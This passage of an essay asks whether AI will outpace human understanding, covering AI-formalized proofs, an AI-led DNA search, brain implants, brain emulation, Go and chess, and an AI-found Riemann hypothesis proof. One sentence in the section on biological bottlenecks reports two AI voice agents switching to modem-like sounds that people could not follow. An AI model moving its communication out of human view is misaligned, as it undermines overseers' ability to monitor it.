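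The other project was the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. About a hundred mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that put the whole proof into Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A person typing one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 41 years to type the resulting 43.1 million lines.

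The agents did more than copy the published proof, as the work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in it, besides many misprints. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how their proof avoids this problem with a different argument. People still did a good deal of the work, and the project's page names 31 contributors.

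Both projects suited machines unusually well. The agents had a written proof to follow, so they didn't have to search blindly for one, as they would with an open problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also checked whether each step was right, so they never had to wait for an experiment. Neither of Pinker's objections therefore applied. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reported that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant for the work on Fermat, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. We do learn that a machine can do a task in less than two weeks that experts expected to spend years on, without any new kind of thought.

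#### The DNA search

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The database covered 1.94 billion groups of similar proteins, according to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*. The agents picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them down to 20. One agent, reading a stretch of viral DNA as plain text, noticed a short sequence that recurred at regular intervals, although nobody had asked it to look for repeats. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

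Anthropic said that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. Mestre doesn't claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He suggested that the model might have been trained on it, but thought a more likely explanation was that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic implied.

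Even if Mestre's second explanation is right, the agents searched far more data in a day than a person could have read. The dispute is about who knew where to look, and speed doesn't supply that part of Einstein's ability. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that AI is good at finding needles in haystacks and can quickly try many unproductive paths. He added that Anthropic's paper had six authors, four of whom were senior molecular biologists.

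Nobody yet knows what the new system does, and Anthropic's scientists have to find out through slow laboratory work. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London said that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively. If the search would have taken a person two months and the laboratory work takes two years, the agents would have cut the project from 26 months to just over 24 by finishing the search in a day.

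## Could people be given the same upgrades?

Deutsch told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, "we can use that very computer or that very technology" to think just as fast. People could use the computer as an outside tool, as they do with a calculator or an AI assistant. To think at its speed themselves, they would need to connect it to their brains with an implant, or run as software instead of in a brain.

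### Outside tools

Tools can give people new abilities as well as save them time. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, have no exact number words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that the Pirahã can match even large sets of objects one to one without error, but fail when they have to remember the quantity. Anyone who has learned to count can remember it. Number words are a tool that people keep in their heads, and Deutsch is right that such tools have extended human thought for thousands of years.

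AI assistants can take over whole stretches of thinking, but the person still has to take in whatever they find out. Xie and Alanwar put the average reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone who read for eight hours a day would need about a century to read the six billion tokens that Anthropic's agents wrote while formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. The researcher who directed them didn't have to read it all, because Lean checked the proof, and got the result years early without thinking any faster.

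### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records signals from neurons and turns them into commands. In the fastest versions, surgeons put tiny electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. As the user tries to speak or move a finger, software learns which signal patterns go with which sounds or keys. A language model then helps correct errors in the output, much as a phone corrects typing.

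Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In July 2023 surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in his brain, according to Particle News' *Brain implant lets man with ALS speak and use a computer independently*. He used them at home for almost two years and produced nearly 2 million words, averaging 56 words a minute. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that the system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests with a 125,000-word vocabulary. At home, Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

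Another speech implant averaged 78 words a minute, according to *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026). An implant for typing, which decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout, was slower, at 22 words a minute. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes that as nearly as fast as the average person texts. In Shanghai, a woman with ALS uses one implant for the sounds of Mandarin and another for its tones. By speaking silently, she can produce about 110 characters a minute with more than 90% accuracy (Inside BCI, *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech*, 2026).

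Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company had 21 participants in January 2026 and that some of them typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, a conversational speed (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)). In November one participant used the implant to give instructions to an AI agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that this was a prototype and that Neuralink had published no detailed figures for its speed or accuracy.

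These devices let paralysed people do some of what others do with their hands and mouths, but they don't make anyone think faster or remember more.

### Ten bits a second

Better electrodes may not help much if the limit is in the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For each task, Zheng and Meister count the possible actions, work out how many such questions it would take to identify the one the person took, and divide by the time.

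An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average. After "elephan", for example, the "t" tells you almost nothing. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Memory contests give similar rates:

| Task | Information | Time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
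| Memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Memorising a string of 0s and 1s | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |

Blindfolded cube solving suggests that slow hands are not the problem. Solvers memorise the cube first and then solve it blindfolded, and they usually spend about as long on each step. If slow hands were the problem, memorising the cube should take much less time than turning it.

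Musk has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that Neuralink is meant to solve it. Zheng and Meister call this the Musk illusion. They think people feel that their minds are full of thoughts waiting to get out because they could think any of many things next, even though they think only one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, which he could already do by telephone. They calculate that Harrell's implant carries just under 5 bits a second, and that Neuralink's target of 140 words a minute would be about 12. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

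#### Objections to the estimate

Walking across a room seems to involve far more than 10 bits a second. Paradromics, another implant maker, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, updated ten times a second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025)). In a comment that Xie and Alanwar describe, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

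Zheng and Meister deliberately leave out such movements, since a typist who hits a key slightly harder still types the same letter. The objection shows that 10 bits a second is a poor measure of everything the brain does, but it doesn't help Musk much, because people can't use unconscious movements, such as ankle adjustments, to write an email.

The number is also rough. Zheng and Meister's list includes 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. Wu, Dufford and colleagues found only 3 to 4 in a laboratory test of how fast people can select what to attend to (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, 2016). These differences are small compared with the gap between people and machines. An AI agent that writes forty times as fast as a person talks produces about 500 bits a second by the same measure.

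More seriously, the estimate measures people's choices, not the thinking behind them. A chess player who considers 32 possible moves for ten minutes and picks one has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit a second, despite thinking the whole time. So the estimate doesn't show how fast people think, but it does suggest that they can only slowly tell a machine what to do or take in what it has done.

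#### Could a better implant get round the limit?

An implant can pick up more than its user wants to say. Paradromics reports that its device can transmit more than 200 bits a second in a benchmark test, but warns that the result may not apply directly to other uses. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals a device can record from the information a computer can decode, and both from what the person means to express. A speech implant has to separate the words its user wants to say from words they are reading silently or have decided to keep to themselves. As the device decodes more, the user has to spend more time confirming what it decoded.

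Getting abilities into the brain is also hard. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain to another's. The pattern would have to fit the second pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, and that fit normally comes from practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain, and whether people's inner stream of thought is faster than their behaviour suggests.

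Deutsch also envisions a different kind of implant that would add hardware for thinking. An implant that let someone relate forty variables at once instead of four would help even if they still talked at 10 bits a second. The speech and typing implants don't attempt this, so we can learn little from their results about whether it would work.

### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would avoid these problems by replacing the brain altogether. With current methods, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. To run an emulation, programmers would also need the strength of each synapse and equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs.

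In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took 1,400 terabytes of images. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.7 billion terabytes.

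Researchers have simulated larger parts of the brain than they have mapped. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team built it from general data about mouse brains, so it doesn't have any particular mouse's memories. Someone who wanted to survive as software would need a scan of their own brain.

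Zheng and Meister estimate that a person has about 100 trillion synapses and that the strength of each takes 5 bits to record. The total is 500 trillion bits, or roughly 60 terabytes (they round it to 50), which would fit on a few hard drives. They think a person learns much less than that. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. But nobody knows how to separate what a person has learned from everything else in the brain, so an emulation would have to copy far more.

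The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second if it is enough to simulate when each neuron fires, 10<sup>22</sup> if the electrical activity within each neuron matters, and 10<sup>25</sup> if its chemistry matters as well. With AI chips that do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that would take a thousand, ten million or ten billion chips. Several supercomputers can already do 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, so if the lowest estimate is right, scanning the brain is a bigger obstacle than computing power.

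### Would the upgrade arrive in time?

Developers can release a faster AI model every few months, but a new implant needs surgery and years of trials. By the end of October 2026, no health authority had approved any Neuralink device, according to Tesla Mag. If machines that think a thousand times faster than people arrive five years before an upgrade that lets people keep up, the machines will have the equivalent of 5,000 years to think in the meantime. They may use some of that time to design the upgrade, but people will already have fallen behind.

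Deutsch has replied to this only in passing. In his 2019 essay he wrote that digital immortality is "on the horizon for humans, too, perhaps sooner than AGI". He gives no argument for the timing. Since he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an AGI in his sense, he could still be right about the order. But people could fall behind even without AGI, because the AIs that he refuses to call AGIs could take their jobs long before anyone can scan a human brain.

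### Would it cost more than another machine?

An employer might have to choose between upgrading a worker and running another copy of an AI. Even on Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, a human emulation running at ordinary human speed would need a thousand chips, which would cost $2,000 an hour if each chip rented for $2 an hour. An AI agent that writes 126 tokens a second would cost about $18 an hour at the standard price of Claude Fable 5.2. Cheaper chips would reduce both costs, so the emulation could remain more expensive.

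Deutsch doesn't discuss this comparison, but he would probably reply that an AGI is a person, so nobody could simply buy another one. He wants AGIs to have full human rights, and presumably they could then demand wages. He has also pointed out that an AGI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy, including the hardware the copy runs on. He was answering Daniel Dennett's claim that nobody could punish an AGI, but the point applies here too.

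That reply may work for AGIs in his sense. It doesn't work for other AIs, since he says that they aren't people and that giving them narrow or humiliating tasks does them no harm. An employer could run as many of these other AIs as it could afford. People might still buy upgrades for themselves to understand more or live longer, as they buy laser eye surgery now. They could then keep up with the machines in understanding but still be too expensive to hire.

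### Would the biological part hold the system back?

Amdahl's law applies to a person with a fast machine as well as to a laboratory. Suppose a project takes a person 100 hours, and a machine can do 95 hours of that work almost instantly. Together they finish in five hours, twenty times as fast as the person alone. If the machine could also do the other five hours of work, it would finish the project in minutes without the person. Keeping the person involved would then be worthwhile only if they improved the result enough to justify the wait.

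Xie and Alanwar describe early signs of what machines gain when they don't have to suit people. In a demonstration in early 2025, two AI voice agents began a conversation in English, discovered they were both machines, and switched to modem-like sounds that people couldn't follow. Research papers leave out failed experiments and technical details to make them easier for people to read. When AI agents received the full record instead, their accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%. On one of the two benchmarks, their success rate at reproducing the results also rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

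Zheng and Meister expect something similar on the roads. They think that when the last human driver retires, engineers could rebuild the roads for machines that react much faster than people. In their view, people should then stay off the roads, just as snails should avoid highways.

Deutsch would probably say that the slow part can be replaced. He told Patel that a device could stand in for any specialised region of the brain, so a faster device could presumably stand in for a slow region. But if the other regions were just as slow, they would have to be replaced too, until little of the original brain remained.

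He might also say that people can choose the problems and leave the rest to the machines. Choosing takes little bandwidth. Picking one goal out of a billion takes 30 bits, or three seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate, and the researcher on the Fermat project gave the agents only occasional instructions. But choosing a good goal can require knowing a lot about what the machines have already found, and someone who needs a century to read eleven days of their work would mostly have to rely on their summaries.

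### Would the upgraded person still be human?

Suppose Maria becomes an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than her old brain. When a friend takes ten seconds to answer a question, the wait feels to her like nearly three hours. She can also quickly make a thousand copies of herself, all of whom remember her childhood. She has kept up with the machines, but her friend hasn't. If the scan left her brain intact, the original Maria hasn't kept up either, because she still thinks at her old speed.

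Deutsch thinks this makes no important difference. He counts every being that creates explanations as a person, so to him Maria is still one, whatever she is made of. One point in favor of this view is that a child also grows up to understand things they couldn't have understood at five, and nobody thinks the adult has made the child obsolete.

But when a child grows up, no five-year-old is left behind to compete with the adult. People who ask whether AGI would make humans obsolete usually want to know what will happen to people like Maria's friend, who may be unable to afford an upgrade or may not want one. Deutsch's definition also makes his conclusion too easy to reach. If AGIs are people, then people would not be superseded even if AGIs did all the thinking and biological humans had nothing left to contribute.

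## Are AI's discoveries beyond human understanding?

People whose minds are never upgraded might still understand what machines discover. By the end of 2026, AI systems had made enough discoveries to test this. Some discoveries are too long to read, so a person could follow any page but never finish. Some are unfamiliar but learnable, as Indian numerals were when they first reached Europe. A discovery would be closed to people if no amount of time and help could make them understand it. McGinn believes this is true of the explanation of consciousness. Only a closed discovery would refute Deutsch's claim that people can understand any explanation.

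### Chess and Go

Chess and Go programs have beaten the best human players for years. If machines have ideas that people can't grasp, some of those ideas should turn up in these games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program from 2017, is an especially good case because it learned chess only by playing against itself, so there was no particular reason to expect it to arrive at human ideas.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position it considers into a long list of numbers. When a concept such as "the king is in danger" applies, those numbers shift in a particular way. The researchers searched for shifts that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if it was typical of AlphaZero's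 games rather than human ones, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after studying examples of it.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero encodes chess knowledge that people didn't have, but that it is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

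The experiment shows that people can learn some of a superhuman player's ideas, but not that they can learn all of them. Only four people took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also excluded every concept that the weaker program couldn't learn from examples, and those may be the hardest ones for people too.

Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and the program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would play it. The move proved strong, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs.

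In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program stronger than any person to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's own choice. The smaller the difference, the better the move. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that didn't appear in any earlier game, and these new moves were more likely than before to be good.

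Some of this is probably copying, since a player can memorise an opening that a program often plays without knowing why it works. But a memorised opening runs out after a few dozen moves at most, and then the player has to make sense of the resulting position. AlphaGo's ideas were mostly unfamiliar but learnable. People still lose to the programs because knowing an idea doesn't give them a machine's ability to calculate.

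### The Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematics has had its own Move 37. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced the proof he had found with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below any given number. Below a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked these errors to the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. Apart from one set that mathematicians understand well, these zeros all lie in a strip between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that they lie on the line down the middle, at ½. If so, the estimate for a trillion can't be wrong by more than about 1.1 million. For very large numbers, roughly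 the first half of the estimate's digits must be right.

#### Who did what

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note on his website. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

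They started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov limited the number of solutions an equation can have by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. He got a much better limit by making the polynomial zero several times at each solution, as (x − 3)<sup>2</sup> is zero twice at 3. If a polynomial of degree 100 is zero five times at each solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

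To check that a polynomial is zero five times at some point, you can use calculus to find its rate of change there, then the rate of change of that, and so on. This doesn't work for whole numbers, since a number like 7 has no rate of change. Alpöge says he found a substitute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes as a chain of mathematical transformations. Each transformation, known as a theta lift, turns one highly symmetrical function into another, which is roughly equivalent to making a polynomial zero one more time.

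Alpöge chose this approach after studying a simplified version of the problem. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. For the primes up to X, the chain needs about √X links, so the primes up to a million need about a thousand. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude had surprised him like this tens of times. He admitted that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

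#### Checking a proof that nobody had read

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. It was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Understanding AI. He said that a version in ordinary mathematical language would take over 250,000 pages, but admitted three days later that this number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages, which would take just over eight years to read at 20 pages a day.

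A Lean proof can be checked without anyone reading it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step against a few basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But people still have to check that the theorem in the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and not something easier with the same name, because the kernel can't.

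The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. In a joint statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), they confirmed that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis exactly as it was already written in Mathlib, in a form experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several kernels, the programs that check proofs, accepted it. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

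The Riemann hypothesis is therefore true, and for a short time nobody could explain why. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, told Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge couldn't explain it either, and wrote in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage, and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Calegari thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, he wrote that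 Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and now everyone could try to read it. Calegari later agreed with a critic that this wording gave Alpöge too little credit.

One of Calegari's readers pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. But each part of that proof had an author who understood it at the time. As of 20 November 2026, no person had ever understood long stretches of the Riemann proof.

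#### A proof without AI?

Conrad had spent months reading a different attempt, by his former student Alessandro Masullo, who had worked for almost 12 years, without AI, on a version of the hypothesis that covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge's. Masullo had planned to spend another year on it. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor and the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Masullo's 940-page draft with a message titled *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Vakil described the draft as "all human, with no AI". Conrad told *The Washington Post* that if they had said nothing, people would have come to believe that human creativity requires AI.

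The draft is unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Calegari doubts the proof will work, partly because he had heard rumours years earlier that Masullo claimed to have proved several other famous conjectures. He also warns that ChatGPT often raises serious objections to easily fixed errors.

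If Masullo succeeds, he will have shown that an unaided human could prove the theorem. But his argument is completely different from Claude's, so his success wouldn't show that anyone can understand Claude's proof.

### Two weeks of reading

Mathematicians began working through Claude's proof immediately, and at least ten summaries of its basic ideas appeared within a day. Siniša Slijepčević of the University of Zagreb told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that the summaries covered only the most superficial 15 to 20% of the proof. The hard part was the exact construction of the chain, which mathematicians now call the theta tower. He compared it to a very deep hole that they had to dig out layer by layer.

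Slijepčević's team gave the job to several dozen AI agents, which finished it in four days. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to stop the agents from getting lost in what Slijepčević called the proof's "dirty" structure. The result was apparently the first complete account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It also showed that some key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names do not appear in the code.

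Alpöge had said that his code was "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version that was 99.6% shorter, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. They also published a longer version that is easier to read. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both new versions prove the same results as the original and passed independent checks.

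Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes to elliptic curves, which number theorists have studied for more than a century. One central idea is to build objects that must be divisible by a very high power of some number but must also be small. For example, a whole number divisible by 2<sup>100</sup> is either zero or has at least 31 digits, so if you can show that it has fewer, it must be zero. Number theorists have used conflicts like this between divisibility and size since the nineteenth century, so at least this part of the proof should look familiar to them.

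On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a much shorter account, which MeteoWeb reports is six pages long. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) reduces the argument to a single remaining estimate. It is not yet a complete proof, because Holtz states that she does not derive one of the required bounds.

| Version | Length | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
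| Original Lean code, 20 November | 17.4 million lines | yes |
| Readable Lean version, 25 November | about 300,000 lines | yes |
| Compact Lean version, 25 November | about 76,000 lines | yes |
| Two written reconstructions | 1,687 and 1,155 pages | no full human review yet |
| Rubinstein's account, 22 November | 265 pages | no, some results still lack readable proofs |
| Holtz's note, 2 December | 6 pages | no, one bound is missing |

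Slijepčević says mathematicians already understand the key elements well. A professional could now read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. He is looking for what mathematicians call a "Proof from the Book", an argument so elegant that it shows the real reason a theorem is true. Mathematicians agree Claude's proof isn't one. Several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis each lack a step or two, and Slijepčević hopes to fill one of these gaps with an idea from the theta tower.

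Alpöge also expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. He wrote on X that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy", Hindustan Times reported. Long arguments have been shortened before. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took about 500 pages to argue that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages.

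Claude's proof was too long to read on the day it appeared, but two weeks later it looked increasingly learnable, though still unfamiliar.

AI wrote large parts of the long reconstructions, and Rubinstein used three models to prepare his account, so a sceptic could object that mathematicians may only be trusting summaries in place of a proof they couldn't read. But Deutsch has never claimed that people must do without help, and a student who learns calculus from a textbook understands it as well as one who works it out alone. The test is whether the mathematicians can now use the ideas themselves. Holtz's note suggests that she can, since she had to know what the argument needs to say exactly which bound is missing.

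On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to another family of functions, but this is a less convincing sign. The extension takes three outside results as given, and people still have to confirm that these match the published theorems. Axiom also uses AI agents for much of its work, so the extension may be better evidence of what machines can do with the method than of what people can.

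### Results that people absorbed quickly

Other proofs have taken less effort to understand. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, under which the zeros can't get too close to the edges of the strip. A preprint dated 30 September showed that none lies beyond ⅞. For very large numbers, this bound guarantees roughly the first eighth of the estimate's digits, while the full hypothesis would guarantee the first half.

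This proof came with a 199-page explanation written by the model. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it used many ideas people had already toyed with. He thought they might have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to combine them. Within weeks, a mathematician had an idea for another proof. According to *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol turned the idea into a first version, which the mathematician understood well enough to improve.

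Claude had produced a smaller result about the same zeros in August. Mathematicians had proved that slightly more than five twelfths of them lie on the line, and Claude raised this to slightly more than two thirds. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Two of the company's mathematicians then worked through it. Ye (2026) has since proved the same bound in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* by combining older papers written without AI. He asks whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. If so, mathematicians already had the ideas they needed but hadn't put them together.

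The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a similar case from computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 4, 5, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. The fastest known methods took about n<sup>2</sup> steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists assumed that no method could be much faster. They had used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

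An internal Anthropic model found a method that takes about n<sup>1.9992</sup> steps. For a billion numbers, the smaller exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, so the discovery matters mainly because it shows that the assumption was false. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams almost certainly understood the proof, since they simplified and strengthened it before publishing it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026).

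Terence Tao did much the same for Erdős problem 1196, one of many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes. An AI model found the first proof, and Tao then found a simpler one.

Some of AI's discoveries are short and easy to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 and announced earlier that year. It is a recipe that turns three numbers into three new ones by adding and multiplying. The conjecture implied that if such a recipe passes a certain test from calculus, two different inputs never produce the same output. Claude's recipe passes the test, but two different inputs produce the same output, so the conjecture is false. Anyone with algebra software can check this in minutes, though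 it is harder to understand why such recipes exist or how to find more of them.

All these results are unfamiliar but learnable. That may be partly because the machines built on human ideas. Language models learn mathematics from what people have written, and Mathlib's definitions are human ones. A model that starts from human concepts is likely to produce new combinations of them, which people can then analyze. Tao told Dwarkesh Patel in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's account so far suggests a new connection. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, but those ingredients need not be new to mathematics.

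AlphaZero didn't start from human concepts, so the grandmasters' progress is better evidence for Deutsch's view than any of the proofs. The evidence is limited, though, because AlphaZero plays only board games.

### What would a closed discovery look like?

A person can check each step of a Lean proof with the same rules that the kernel uses. At ten minutes a line, eight hours a day, checking the compact Riemann proof would take a little over four years. But the person might still understand none of it, like the person in Searle's Chinese room.

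People could check every step of a closed proof but would never understand the idea behind it, even after machines had shortened the proof as much as they could and mathematicians had spent decades teaching it to each other. Other machines would learn the idea from a brief explanation and use it to prove new theorems.

The last condition matters because some things are incomprehensible only for lack of an idea to understand. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions White can force checkmate in 549 moves, and grandmasters can't see the purpose of most of them. The computers found these moves by working backwards from every possible checkmate and storing the results in a huge table, so they have no insight that grandmasters lack. If the table contains no shorter pattern, it is too long to read and there is nothing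 more to understand.

Researchers could look for a closed concept by extending the experiment with the grandmasters, giving the same examples of a concept to people and to a program that doesn't yet have it. Suppose the program learned the concept from a few hundred examples, while the best players couldn't recognise it in new positions after years of practice with machine tutors. If this kept happening with similar concepts, closure would be the most likely explanation. Deutsch could still answer that the players needed more time or an implant, but each year of failure would weaken that answer.

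A concept that relates many variables at once would be a good candidate for a discovery beyond human understanding, since the academics in Halford's experiment already failed with five. People as they are now may be unable to understand a pattern with forty variables if understanding it requires seeing the whole pattern at once, but they can understand it if it is enough to calculate with the pattern and explain each part in turn.

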